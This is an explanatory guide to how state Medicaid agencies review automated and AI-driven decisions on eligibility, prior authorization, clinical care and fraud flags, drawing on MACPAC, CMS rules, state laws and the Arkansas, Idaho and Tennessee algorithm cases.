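Suppose a notice of noncompliance is dated 1 March 2027. The state presumes that the person received it on 6 March, so she has until 4 April to respond. If she doesn't, her coverage must end by 31 May, or sooner if her eligibility period runs out first.

Some people will lose coverage without receiving a notice of noncompliance. A state may choose to send the ordinary renewal form first. If the person doesn't return it and the state also lacks proof of something besides compliance, such as her address, the state can end her coverage under the ordinary renewal procedure. The reviewer should record every missing item, because what is missing determines which procedure applies.

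A wrong finding can also keep a person from getting the federal tax credit that helps people buy private coverage on an exchange, because the credit is unavailable to anyone who would qualify for Medicaid but for this requirement. She can reapply for Medicaid at any time, and states may not impose a waiting period, but she may be uninsured in the meantime. A proposed termination therefore ranks near the top under the factors used earlier to set the depth of review.

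### What the Coalition for Health AI recommends

The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit membership organization, published two guides in May 2026 on using AI for these checks. One, *AI for Medicaid Adjudication* by the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid, covers people already enrolled. It advises states to prohibit fully automated denials and disenrollments in both their vendor contracts and their own policies.

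It also recommends against denying benefits by default when data are missing, outdated or contradictory. The software should instead pause, ask for clarification or send the case to an employee. In one example, wage data are missing or 60 days old, so the system marks the case as uncertain and cannot disenroll the person until someone has reviewed the file.

The coalition's definition of review is more demanding than Policy 550's. It requires a trained caseworker to make the final determination before any adverse action, with access to the underlying information and the authority to override the software, and to document the decision. It sets no minimum time for the review.

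For new applicants, the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *AI for Medicaid Enrollment* recommends human review when automated document checks fail or the system has low confidence in a result. It also suggests using fixed rules instead of AI for simple, predictable tasks. Its language on denials is weaker, with a ban on autonomous denials without review appearing only among the examples in an appendix.

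The coalition lists a system of confidence scores as an idea for states to consider. Cases that score at least 95% would get streamlined approval, those from 80% to 94% would go to an employee for confirmation, and those below 80% would need more information. An agency should test these cutoffs before adopting them. A score of 95% is useful only if about 95 of every 100 such cases turn out to be correct. People with several part-time jobs may get lower scores because their records are harder to match, and would then face more requests for documents than people with one steady job.

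The guides record what a group of organizations could agree on and do not test whether the advice works. The participants included the insurer Centene, the software company UiPath and many community health centers, but the published list includes no state Medicaid agency. A proposal was automatically dropped only if about two-thirds of voters wanted to exclude it.

### A case with 52 of the required 80 hours

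Suppose a woman's coverage is up for renewal in summer 2027, in a state that requires one month of compliance between renewals. Payroll data show 52 hours of work in May. Her last application listed two employers, but the state has no recent data from the second. The software marks her as noncompliant and drafts a notice.

The obvious next step is to look for the missing employer. It may be unnecessary, because several other facts could settle the case:

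| What the reviewer should establish | What would settle the case |
|---|---|
| Whether the woman is exempt | A child aged 13 or under in her household, a pregnancy, or medical claims that show a serious condition |
| What she earned in May | At least $580, which she would reach by working 52 hours at $11.16 an hour |
| Whether she complied in another month | Any one month since her last renewal with 80 hours or $580 |
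| Whether she did anything else that counts | Another 28 hours; a three-credit college course adds about 39 |
| Whether the second job is missing from the data | Another 28 hours, or enough pay to bring her total to $580 |

The reviewer should check the woman's pay early because the state already uses income data to determine eligibility. The test uses her household income as Medicaid defines it, so a husband's wages may count too. If the total is at least $580, she has met the requirement, and the state may not ask her to prove her hours.

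The reviewer also has to find out where the figure of 52 hours came from, because the state may have calculated it from income instead of using a record of time worked. When a state knows a person's monthly income but not her hours, it may divide the income by the federal minimum wage of $7.25. CMS gives the example of someone with $380 in monthly income, whom the state may credit with 52 hours.

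If the woman earned that $380 at $15 an hour, she worked only about 25 hours. The state can still credit her with 52 hours, but only while it has no record of her actual hours, so asking for time sheets could reduce her credit to 25. Asking for proof of pay from the second job would be simpler, because another $200 would bring her to $580.

If none of the other facts settles the case, the reviewer searches for the second employer under both its legal and trading names, and checks how recent the payroll data are. The reviewer should also confirm that the records belong to the right woman. If the employer still doesn't appear, the notice of noncompliance can go out. It should name the missing job so the woman knows which document would help.

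She might reply with a pay stub showing 30 hours. The state must add them to the 52 it already had, for a total of 82. She doesn't need to prove the first job again. Until the end of 2027, a state may also accept other information, such as a written statement, even if a document exists. From 2028, it must require documents when they are reasonably available.

The coalition advises that software never deny coverage by default when data are missing, but the federal rule requires a state to end coverage if a person does not show within 30 days that she complied or is exempt. If she doesn't reply, even a sympathetic caseworker cannot leave her case open indefinitely.

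The reviewer can still prevent a wrong termination at this stage. Before approving the final notice, she should check whether the earlier notice came back undelivered, whether newer wage data have arrived and whether the woman qualifies for Medicaid on another basis. She should also look for an unopened reply in the agency's mail or document system.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Deciding how many hours of help a person needs at home requires judgment, unlike counting the hours a person worked in a month. Arkansas pays for attendants who help people with disabilities to bathe, dress and eat. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours to approve. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm.

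A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire. The software used some of the answers to put the person into a group, and each group had a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

The nurses chose which answers to enter but could not change the hours that resulted, even when they could see that someone would be left without help for much of the day. They had the competence and evidence to catch the error, and their presence at the assessment could make the process look like human review.

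Patients noticed the cuts first, but they couldn't tell what had caused them. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and questioned how the software had reached particular results. The litigation showed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which in most cases reduced the hours of the people affected. No one reviewing a single case could easily have found this, because the mistake was in the code and not in any patient's answers.

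The state courts decided the case on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm. In May 2018, a trial judge barred its use permanently unless the state adopted it properly, because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change. In a separate case in 2016, a federal judge found that the department's notices did not adequately explain the cuts.

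The state courts did not decide whether the algorithm measured need accurately. The ruling therefore supports a duty to tell the public before introducing such a tool, but it does not establish a general right to have a nurse decide.

### Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, the quality of the formula itself became the issue. The state's Medicaid program gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for services that help them live outside institutions. An assessor recorded each person's abilities and needs, and a spreadsheet formula used this information to calculate the budget. The state had derived the formula from data about past participants.

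The person and her support team then had to plan her services within that amount. State staff could reconsider the amount if her needs had changed, and she could appeal. But neither she nor the staff member who explained the budget could easily tell whether the formula had produced the right amount for her.

In 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply. When families asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Some of them sued in January 2012, in the case that became *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court ordered the state to disclose the formula. Experts could then examine it and the data behind it.

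They found that the state had discarded a large share of its original records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on what remained. The state had also failed to test regularly whether the budgets matched people's needs.

In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected participants from the cuts, because the state's notices had not properly explained them. In March 2016 the trial court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state argued that people could correct errors by appealing, but the court did not accept this as an adequate remedy. The two sides later settled, and Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

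This decision goes further than the Arkansas ruling because it concerns accuracy. Adding a human reviewer would not have solved the problem unless she had a better measure of need than the formula. An agency that sets benefit levels by formula should compare the results with independent assessments for a sample of people before it relies on them, and repeat the comparison every year. Anyone reviewing an individual budget should know how often the formula has been wrong and for whom.

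### Tennessee's eligibility system

Tennessee's problems arose in an ordinary eligibility system. In 2019 the state's Medicaid program, TennCare, introduced software that the consulting firm Deloitte built to process applications and renewals. The software gathered data about each household, applied the eligibility rules and generated notices.

Some data did not load correctly, and the software put some people in the wrong households. It also ended coverage without checking every category of Medicaid, so a person who no longer qualified in one category could lose coverage even if she qualified in another, for example because of a disability.

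Unlike the Arkansas nurses, TennCare's staff could correct a record and restore coverage, and they did so for many of the people who sued. But staff usually acted after someone had complained, appealed or found a lawyer. A person who assumed the notice was right might never have reached anyone who could correct the mistake.

Families who had lost coverage and the legal aid groups that took up their cases exposed the failures. They filed *A.M.C. v. Smith* in March 2020, and it became a class action. In August 2024, after a trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that TennCare had violated federal Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that people should not need luck, persistence and determined lawyers to get coverage they are entitled to.

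The Arkansas and Tennessee systems were not AI in the sense of a model that keeps learning from data, and Idaho's was a fixed formula. An agency that exempts such software from review because it isn't AI would exempt the kinds of systems that caused these losses.

The Tennessee failure also suggests a check for the community engagement requirement, under which states must likewise consider every other basis for Medicaid before ending coverage. The reviewer should ask for a list of the eligibility categories the software tested and the fact that ruled out each one. If the entry for disability reads "no data", the software has not ruled it out, and the termination notice should wait until someone has checked for a disability.

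## Reviewing clinical decisions and prior authorization

Qualifying for Medicaid does not guarantee any particular treatment. For many services, the provider must first obtain prior authorization. States and managed care plans commonly require it for surgery, hospital stays, medical equipment, behavioral health care, long-term care and prescription drugs. These reviews involve clinical judgments, such as whether a patient needs an operation, so they require expertise that an eligibility specialist doesn't have.

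### From request to decision

Software can act at nearly every step between a doctor's order and the prior authorization decision, according to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter in the commission's June report to Congress. The table follows an example request for an MRI scan of a Medicaid patient's injured knee. The errors in the last column are illustrations.

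| Step | What software may do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's office checks whether the scan needs approval | Look up the payer's rules or search a coverage manual with a chatbot | The rule is out of date |
| The office submits the request | Pull facts from the medical record and draft the request with generative AI | The draft mentions physical therapy that the patient never had |
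| The state or plan receives it | Turn a fax into searchable data and choose a reviewer | A lost page makes the request look incomplete |
| The payer compares it with clinical criteria | Approve it under if-then rules or refer it to a clinician | The rules are right but the extracted facts are wrong |
| A clinician decides the cases that software did not approve | Extract and sort facts from the file | A failed earlier treatment is missing |
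| The payer sends its decision | Draft the reason for a denial | The reason reads well but isn't the clinician's reason |

The payer's clinician may be reading a request that another AI tool wrote. In one case study that MACPAC cites, generative AI cut the time to draft a request for orthopedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes. Georgia's Policy 550 probably doesn't cover such a draft, because the doctor's office acts for the patient, not the state. The payer's clinician should therefore check the claims that decide the case against the medical notes, even when the request looks complete.

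At the fourth step, software can approve the scan without anyone reading the request. A vendor has reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. The patient gets the scan sooner, and clinicians have more time for difficult requests.

If the software counts as AI, Georgia's Policy 550 would remove much of that advantage by requiring a person to review each approval before it goes out. The Department of Community Health could exempt approvals that give the patient everything the provider requested, and have clinicians check a sample of them instead.

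Software also rejects some requests for administrative reasons. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies a request if it is incomplete or if the service doesn't need approval, then sends the provider the reason and instructions for resubmitting. The patient still has to wait, even though no one has judged her medical need. An employee should look at any urgent request that the system marks as incomplete, since the payer's software may have lost the missing page.

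### What states and plans told MACPAC

MACPAC reviewed federal and state policies and published research, and interviewed state and federal officials, managed care plans, software vendors, and representatives of providers and beneficiaries. It counted both AI and rules-based algorithms as automation. It focused mainly on decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a covered service. MACPAC did not examine how payers set their clinical criteria, so it could not identify tools that correctly apply bad criteria.

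Every state and plan that MACPAC interviewed used some automation, most often rules-based algorithms. States used AI less in fee-for-service Medicaid than plans did in managed care. The organizations that let software make decisions said consistently that the software could only approve a request or refer it to a clinician, and that people reviewed every denial based on medical need.

In *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, a January presentation of the same research, Jones and Rogers (2026) reported that virtually all states and plans said they did not use automation for final decisions. This seems inconsistent with the June chapter, in which some of them approve requests with no human review, since an approval is also a final decision. The most likely explanation is that the people interviewed were thinking of denials.

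These are also the organizations' own accounts, and MACPAC did not audit a sample of denials to see whether anyone had read the files. A beneficiary advocate told the commission that a coding error in one state's prior authorization algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people. Either nobody reviewed those denials or the reviewers missed the error. Advocates also told Jones and Rogers that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a fair and thorough review. Reports of very rapid denials by doctors at the insurer Cigna had already raised that concern.

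Nobody knows how often automation leads to wrongful denials in Medicaid. MACPAC found no data on how automation affects Medicaid denial rates, and no study of any insurance program that compared denials or wrongful denials with and without automation.

The closest figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover people on Medicare. A Senate subcommittee found that one plan denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay, in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase coincided with the plan's automation initiatives, but the plan may also have changed its criteria or received different requests. The figures don't measure how many of the denials were wrong.

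States are poorly placed to know how their health plans use automation. None of those interviewed reported overseeing it routinely, and some said they might notice it only if the plans' overall figures changed.

### Why the federal rule does not expressly exclude software

Under 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), every Medicaid managed care contract must require that "an individual who has appropriate expertise" makes any decision to deny a request or authorize less than the provider requested. The expertise must be in addressing the enrollee's medical, behavioral health, or long-term care needs (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Coverage and authorization of services*).

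"Individual" ordinarily means a person, and MACPAC reads it that way. But the rule does not mention software or explain what it means to "make" a decision, so it does not expressly rule out the argument that a plan's medical director made thousands of denials by approving the algorithm that produced them. That argument is weak, because the rule requires expertise in "the enrollee's" needs, which suggests someone considering one patient at a time.

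An earlier version, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, required "a health care professional" with clinical expertise in treating the patient's condition. The newer wording drops "health care professional", probably to let people with experience in disability support decide on services such as home care, which are only partly medical. That phrase most clearly excluded a computer, so the newer wording is easier to misread.

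Fee-for-service Medicaid has no equivalent rule. The section that governs it, 42 CFR 440.230 in eCFR's *Requirements and Limits Applicable to All Services*, doesn't specify who must make a denial. Since January 2026, it has required states to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, with notice and a right to a hearing. It also forbids arbitrary denials of required services based solely on a person's diagnosis.

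The difference probably reflects who bears the cost. A managed care plan can keep money it doesn't spend on care, so federal rules impose detailed duties on it through its contract. Fee-for-service rules have traditionally left more to the state. Another regulation calls for health professionals to review the quality and appropriateness of Medicaid services in general, but MACPAC notes it isn't tied to prior authorization decisions.

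Fee-for-service programs that use automation told MACPAC that they require a clinician to review denials. 42 CFR 440.230 does not require this review, so a state could drop it as long as it met the section's conditions. Georgia's Policy 550 only partly fills this gap, because it requires a human reviewer but does not require that person to be an expert.

The managed care rule also bars plans from paying reviewers, whether people or companies, in a way that gives them an incentive to deny medically necessary services. A state should therefore look at how a plan pays its software vendor as well as its clinicians. A vendor that earned a share of the money saved by cutting approved hours would have the kind of incentive the rule prohibits.

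### MACPAC's recommendations and the federal response

On 7 May 2026, all 17 MACPAC commissioners voted for four recommendations. The first three are for the US health secretary, who would direct CMS to act. The fourth is for the states.

1. CMS should issue guidance that 438.210(b)(3) requires a person with appropriate expertise to review and authorize every denial based on medical necessity, including partial denials. Automation alone could not make such a decision, and each one would have to reflect the individual's needs.
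2. CMS should amend 440.230 to require a person with appropriate expertise to make these decisions in fee-for-service Medicaid.
3. CMS should explain how states can use existing oversight, such as inspections of new plans, external quality reviews and annual reports, to monitor plans' use of automation.
4. States should amend their managed care contracts to require plans to disclose how they use automation, including how they test and oversee it.

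The wording of the first recommendation could weaken the existing rule. The rule requires a person to *make* the decision, whereas MACPAC would have CMS explain this as a duty to "review and authorize" it. A nurse who glances at a proposed denial and signs it has arguably authorized it, but it is harder to claim that she made the decision. CMS could avoid this problem by keeping the word "make" in its guidance.

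States can carry out the fourth recommendation through their own contracts without waiting for CMS, and nothing in 440.230 stops them from requiring expert reviewers in fee-for-service Medicaid.

CMS does not appear to have replied publicly to the recommendations. The online managed care regulations had not changed on these points by 8 July 2026, and the fee-for-service regulations had not changed by 13 August. When CMS answered comments on an earlier prior authorization rule in 2024, it acknowledged that payers might automate decisions but did not change the wording.

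In April 2026, before the commissioners voted, CMS proposed another prior authorization rule. It would extend many of the existing requirements to prescription drugs and make plans publish the number of requests they approve and deny, in addition to percentages. In its June letter on the proposal, *2026 CMS Interoperability Standards and Prior Authorization for Drugs Proposed Rule* (2026), MACPAC suggested that plans also report their use of automation in prior authorization decisions.

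The letter also asked CMS to consider separate figures for particular services or groups of patients. Existing rules combine the figures for all services other than drugs, which can hide a serious problem. If a plan handles 100,000 requests and 2,000 are for home care, doubling the home care denial rate from 10% to 20% would add 200 denials but raise the plan's overall denial rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The published measures also have no separate category for partial approvals, so a state should tell its plans how to count them.

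CMS has been clearer about Medicare than about Medicaid. Its February 2024 guidance lets Medicare Advantage plans use algorithms to assist with decisions, but a plan must base each decision on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or clinical notes. A plan may not deny coverage solely because software predicts that a typical patient would recover sooner. It also may not use AI to change coverage criteria over time or to apply hidden criteria. CMS refers states to Medicare guidance as a resource, but it doesn't bind Medicaid plans.

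CMS also runs a pilot called WISeR, which uses AI in prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), CMS says licensed clinicians determine all recommendations not to pay. CMS left this kind of clinician review out of its fee-for-service Medicaid rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot has produced inappropriately high denial rates. It sued CMS in March 2026 for records on the pilot's safeguards and performance.

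A CMS roadmap from November 2026 points toward wider use of clinical AI, though National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes it as non-binding. CMS wants a national standard to replace state-by-state regulation of clinical AI, and would judge tools by whether they are "better than today". Applying that test to prior authorization would require first measuring how many denials are wrong today.

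### State laws on AI in prior authorization

Seven states had passed laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025. MACPAC counts six that require human review of denials. Indiana's law is mainly about publishing requirements and results.

| State | Tools covered | Rule on denials | Another duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | AI | A licensed provider individually reviews each one | None listed by MACPAC |
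| California | AI and rules-based algorithms | A licensed, competent provider decides | Tools must use the patient's own clinical information |
| Illinois | AI and rules-based algorithms | A clinical peer decides | Automated processes must use accredited, evidence-based criteria |
| Indiana | Not specific to AI | No human review requirement | Publish approval and denial figures |
| Maryland | AI | AI cannot be the sole basis | Review tools every quarter for accuracy |
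| Nebraska | AI | A physician or clinical peer decides | Disclose the use of AI publicly |
| Texas | AI and rules-based algorithms | Only a human reviewer may deny | Allow the insurance commissioner to audit tools |

The Illinois entry follows KFF, which reports that only a clinical peer may deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. MACPAC's chapter counts Illinois among the states that require human review of all denials, but its table describes the Illinois duty as covering appeals of automated denials, which would be a much weaker requirement. A health plan working in Illinois should read the statute.

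MACPAC summarizes California's law as requiring a licensed provider to make final approvals as well as denials. If that summary is right, a plan could not let software give final approval for a knee scan, so anyone designing automatic approvals should check the law's wording first.

A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is easy to satisfy without a real review, because a plan could claim that a nurse's signature made the decision partly human. Nebraska has the same ban but also requires a physician or clinical peer to make the decision, so a regulator can ask whether one did.

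KFF also names Alabama, Utah and Washington among the states that had enacted laws by 28 April 2026. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for these decisions to base them on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires disclosure of AI use to the public, regulators, providers and enrollees. Washington requires insurers to apply AI tools fairly and without discrimination. MACPAC had listed Washington's bill as pending.

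These laws may not apply to Medicaid reviewers. MACPAC's table has Medicaid in its title, but the first seven states acted under their authority over commercial health plans. Indiana is the only state for which the table addresses Medicaid. Its law excludes fee-for-service, and the state was still analyzing the effect on managed care.

For the other nine, whether the law applies to Medicaid depends on how each statute defines a health plan or a utilization reviewer, the company or person who decides whether care is necessary. The same company may sell commercial insurance and run a Medicaid plan, and a law can cover only one of them. A law on commercial insurers is unlikely to bind a state agency that decides fee-for-service requests itself. A state can settle the question for its Medicaid plans by writing the duty into their contracts.

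### A request for 40 hours of home care

For example, a provider might ask a Medicaid plan for 40 hours of home care a week for a man with multiple sclerosis. The plan's tool compares the request with his records and displays the recommendation "Approve 28 hours."

When a provider requests 40 hours of care a week for a year and the plan would authorize only 28, the decision is an adverse determination because it grants less than the provider requested. The patient would lose 12 hours a week, or 624 over the year. Federal rules require a person with appropriate expertise to make that decision, even if the software's output is labeled an approval. Authorizing all 40 hours for only six months would also be an adverse determination.

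If a health plan's system sends only cases labeled "denials" to a clinician, a case with a different label could skip review even though the patient would get less than was requested. The system should instead compare the amount, duration and scope of the proposed service with the request, and send a clinician every case in which the patient would get less.

The clinician should consider the man's needs before she looks at the figure of 28. Federal rules require the health plan to base long-term care on a current needs assessment and to follow his person-centered service plan, which sets out his goals and the support he needs. The health plan must also consider his continuing needs and may not arbitrarily cut hours solely because of his diagnosis.

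The clinician finds two assessments in the patient's file. The tool used the older one, from before a fall, when he could often get to the toilet alone. It also removed all help with housework because his daughter's name appears in the household record. The clinician calls the daughter, who now works full time but is willing to do the shopping, which takes three hours a week.

| Task | Hours requested | Tool's proposal | What the clinician finds | Her decision |
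|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing and dressing | 10.5 | 10.5 | Both assessments agree | 10.5 |
| Toileting and moving around | 14 | 7 | He has needed help every time since the fall | 14 |
| Meals | 10.5 | 10.5 | Both assessments agree | 10.5 |
| Housework and shopping | 5 | 0 | His daughter will do three hours of shopping | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | | 37 |

The last row is correct only if the state's rules let the plan count help that a relative has agreed to give. If they don't, the answer is 40. She should also ask the provider about anything unclear in the assessment. For example, a weekly total can look sufficient even if he would be alone every night.

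Her decision for 37 hours is still an adverse determination. The man and his provider must receive notice, and the reason should be specific enough for him to contest, such as "Your daughter told us she will do three hours of shopping a week." A reason such as "28 hours meets your needs" would have hidden both of the tool's mistakes. In MACPAC's focus groups on managed care denials, most participants hadn't understood why their plan refused a service, and many people receive only generic reasons.

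The clinician's specialty also matters. A surgeon may know less about getting a patient safely from bed to the toilet than a nurse or social worker who has spent years arranging home care. The federal rule lets the plan choose a reviewer with that experience. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the total hours of care, an authority the nurses in Arkansas did not have.

If she can't reach the daughter before the seven-day deadline, she doesn't have to accept the tool's figure. The plan can extend the deadline by up to 14 days if it needs more information and the delay is in the man's interest. It could also authorize the full 40 hours while she finishes her review, so he isn't left without care.

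Finally, she should tell whoever manages the tool that it used an outdated assessment. It may have made the same error in other cases, some of which may already be closed.

### Care in state-run facilities

State agencies also treat patients directly, for example in psychiatric hospitals and prisons. An AI output there may influence a diagnosis or a dose, and a mistake can harm the patient within hours. People confined in these facilities usually can't choose another doctor, so they depend more on the staff to notice an error.

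California Correctional Health Care Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers medical care in the state's prisons and took effect on 18 March 2026. It requires licensed health care staff to validate and oversee generative AI in clinical settings, including when it supports a diagnosis, documents care or summarizes information. When an output would directly affect a person, a qualified human reviewer must be the "ultimate decision maker".

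Suppose a tool writes up a prison doctor's visit and records "no known allergies", although the patient said he was allergic to penicillin. The doctor who saw him is the best person to check the note because she heard what he said, but the policy's wording would also allow a licensed employee who wasn't at the visit to check it. The check should happen before the note enters his record, since the next clinician may prescribe from it.

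The policy goes further than Georgia's in a few ways. It requires human review of processes and inputs as well as outputs, so someone should check that the tool received the right patient's file. Staff may not connect a generative tool to the electronic health record without a risk assessment and approval from the chief information officer and, where applicable, a chief medical officer. If the tool could cause harm, a process that doesn't use AI must be available. An information security officer must audit compliance at least every two years, but the policy does not require testing whether reviewers catch clinical errors.

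The policy's main gap is that it covers only generative AI. A model that scores a prisoner's risk of suicide makes a prediction and may produce no text, so it would probably fall outside the policy even though a mistake could be fatal. By comparison, the list of effects that call for a reviewer is oddly broad and includes harm to the global financial system and the planet. A nurse would learn more from a short list of the clinical facts she must check.

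Georgia's state psychiatric hospitals fall outside Policy 550, but the statewide standard for generative AI should still apply to chart summaries there.

A federal nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, covers a wider range of clinical tools, including scores and paper checklists. It applies to health programs that receive funding from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which would include a state hospital that bills Medicaid. The hospital may not use these tools to discriminate based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use those characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

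A hospital can fulfill its duty to search for inputs such as race and still miss a biased tool that doesn't use them. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used patients' past health costs to estimate how much care they needed. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had lower costs because they had less access to care. Such a tool can make this error without any information about race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a clinician reading one score at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern. To find it, the hospital has to compare the scores with patients' actual health across groups.

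The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately considers whether clinical software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, but this condition remains because it is in the statute.

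A tool that recommends a lower dose of lithium could meet this condition by showing the patient's kidney results, the guideline it applied and any missing data, all of which a psychiatrist can check. If the tool shows only "high risk, 87", she has nothing to check that score against. The exemption also has other conditions, which exclude software that analyzes medical images, for example.

The FDA's test concerns the product's design, so a tool can pass it even if a hurried psychiatrist reads only the recommendation. FDA authorization of a device also doesn't guarantee that she can see its reasoning. Before buying a clinical tool, a state hospital should ask the vendor which route it relies on, then have one of its own clinicians try to explain a recommendation from the information on the screen.

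## Reviewing payment and fraud decisions

Prior authorization happens before treatment. After treatment, the provider submits a claim, and the state may use software to score how likely the claim is to be wrong. A bad score affects the provider first, but patients can also lose care if a clinic runs out of money while it waits for payment.

A claim can be improper without being fraudulent. Billing an hour for a 45-minute session is improper whether the therapist lied or misread her notes. Federal Medicaid rules define fraud as intentional deception, and a score based on billing patterns can't show what anyone intended.

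### From a risk score to a financial action

A state can respond to a score in six ways. The harsher the response, the better the evidence should be.

| Action | Evidence it needs | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the claim | The claim passes the ordinary checks | Software, if the state's rules allow it, with staff checking a sample |
| Hold the claim | A specific question, such as two visits at the same hour | Software can start a short hold; an employee confirms or lifts it within days |
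| Request records | A question that the records could answer | An employee, who names the records she needs |
| Deny the claim | The rule it breaks and the facts that prove it | An employee, or a clinician if the question is medical necessity |
| Recover money already paid | The same proof for each claim, or a valid random sample | An auditor, with a way for the provider to appeal |
| Suspend the provider's payments | A credible allegation of fraud that the state has verified | An investigator and a senior official |

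Most entries in the last column are recommendations. No general federal rule stops software from paying or rejecting routine claims, such as those with an invalid patient number. Georgia's Policy 550 is stricter and requires a person to review an AI score before the agency uses it to pay, hold or deny a claim.

A hold can last longer than it first appears because federal deadlines for paying "clean" claims don't cover claims under review for medical necessity or under investigation for fraud. In *Senate HHS Special Hearing* (2025), Arizona's Medicaid agency, the Arizona Health Care Cost Containment System (AHCCCS), reported that it had no clean behavioral health claims waiting for a decision but 10,601 under review, with an average age of 97 days. An agency should therefore report the waiting time for held claims separately.

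Requested records also need checking. FOX 10 Phoenix's *AZ Medicaid agency bans clinic over alleged fraud using AI, recruitment bonuses* (2026) reports that AHCCCS alleged one clinic's staff used ChatGPT to write clinical notes that they copied and pasted for billing. Each note might look convincing by itself, so a reviewer is more likely to notice the copying if she compares several patients' notes.

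### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a state receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are improper. Its tool catches 80% of the improper claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Proper claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, so about three in four are wrong. Proper claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of the proper ones produces far more flags than the improper ones do.

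The tool is still useful. A flagged claim has about a 25% chance of being improper, compared with 2% for a claim picked at random. AHCCCS listed faster review, from 1.2 claims an hour to 7, among its improvements in 2025. At 7 an hour, a reviewer would need about 35 minutes to find one improper claim among those flagged, compared with about seven hours if she picked claims at random. Reviewing all 650 flagged claims would take about 93 hours.

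The reviewer should expect to release most of the flagged claims. If she agreed with every flag, she would wrongly deny 490 claims. A manager who doesn't know these numbers might think she is too lenient for releasing three-quarters of the flagged claims, but that is the correct result here.

An agency can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold. If the tool then flagged 1% of the proper claims and caught 60% of the improper ones, 120 of its 218 flags would be right, but it would miss 80 improper claims instead of 40. The agency should choose the threshold itself, because a vendor may prefer whichever setting makes its product look better.

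The results also depend heavily on how common improper claims are. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* reports that CMS sampled 330 claims whose funding it had paused and found that 78 (24%) did not qualify for payment. If 24% of the 10,000 claims in the example were improper, the same tool would flag 2,300 claims, about 83% of them correctly.

CMS drew the sample behind the 24% figure mostly from services and providers it already considered high-risk, and KFF attributes the failures to documentation errors, so the figure is not a fraud rate. A state can't assume that the rate for one group of claims holds for another, so it should check a random sample of its own before deciding how much weight to give a flag.

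#### A small clinic

Suppose a clinic submits 200 proper claims, worth $40,000 in total, every two weeks. The tool will wrongly flag about 10 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none is less than 1 in 20,000. Almost every honest clinic of this size will have flagged claims in every payment cycle, so having some flagged claims is very weak evidence against a provider.

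If the state holds only the flagged claims, it delays about $2,000 of the clinic's payments per cycle, or about $13,000 over a 90-day hold. Holding everything the clinic bills for the same period would delay about $257,000. A clinic with a $30,000 payroll every two weeks could probably survive the smaller hold but not the larger one.

In October 2025, Arizona's AHCCCS had 8,004 behavioral health claims that had been under review for more than 30 days. They came from 138 providers and totaled $5.2 million as billed, an average of about $38,000 per provider. About three-quarters were resubmissions, so part of the wait came from providers having to correct earlier claims.

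### Arizona's AI-informed prepayment review

Arizona has good reason to check Medicaid claims before paying them, because it usually recovers only a fraction of the money it pays to dishonest providers. Providers defrauded the program of at least $2.5 billion in a scheme that disproportionately affected Native Americans who needed addiction treatment, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Arizona Launches AI-informed System to Detect Medicaid Fraud Before Payment* (2026). Some patients never received legitimate treatment.

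Critics in the legislature say the state's response also hurt some legitimate providers. Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona governor announces ‘first-of-its-kind’ AI insurance review for state Medicaid program* describes a year of Senate committee hearings on the crackdown. The committee's chair, Carine Werner, argued that months-long review delays had led some providers to close clinics or stop seeing patients.

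In May 2026, Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs announced a tool that would rank claims by their risk of fraud, waste and abuse before payment. Staff would review the riskiest claims, and compliant providers would be paid sooner. Minnesota had already begun a prepayment review that its vendor called "AI-enabled," so it is doubtful that Arizona's tool was the first of its kind in the country, although the Arizona Governor's Office (2026) said it believed so.

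AHCCCS launched the tool, Alivia 360, on 29 June. It covers only fee-for-service claims, which made up about 10% of the agency's spending in fiscal year 2025. Its initial focus was behavioral health and transport to medical appointments.

#### What the reviewers do

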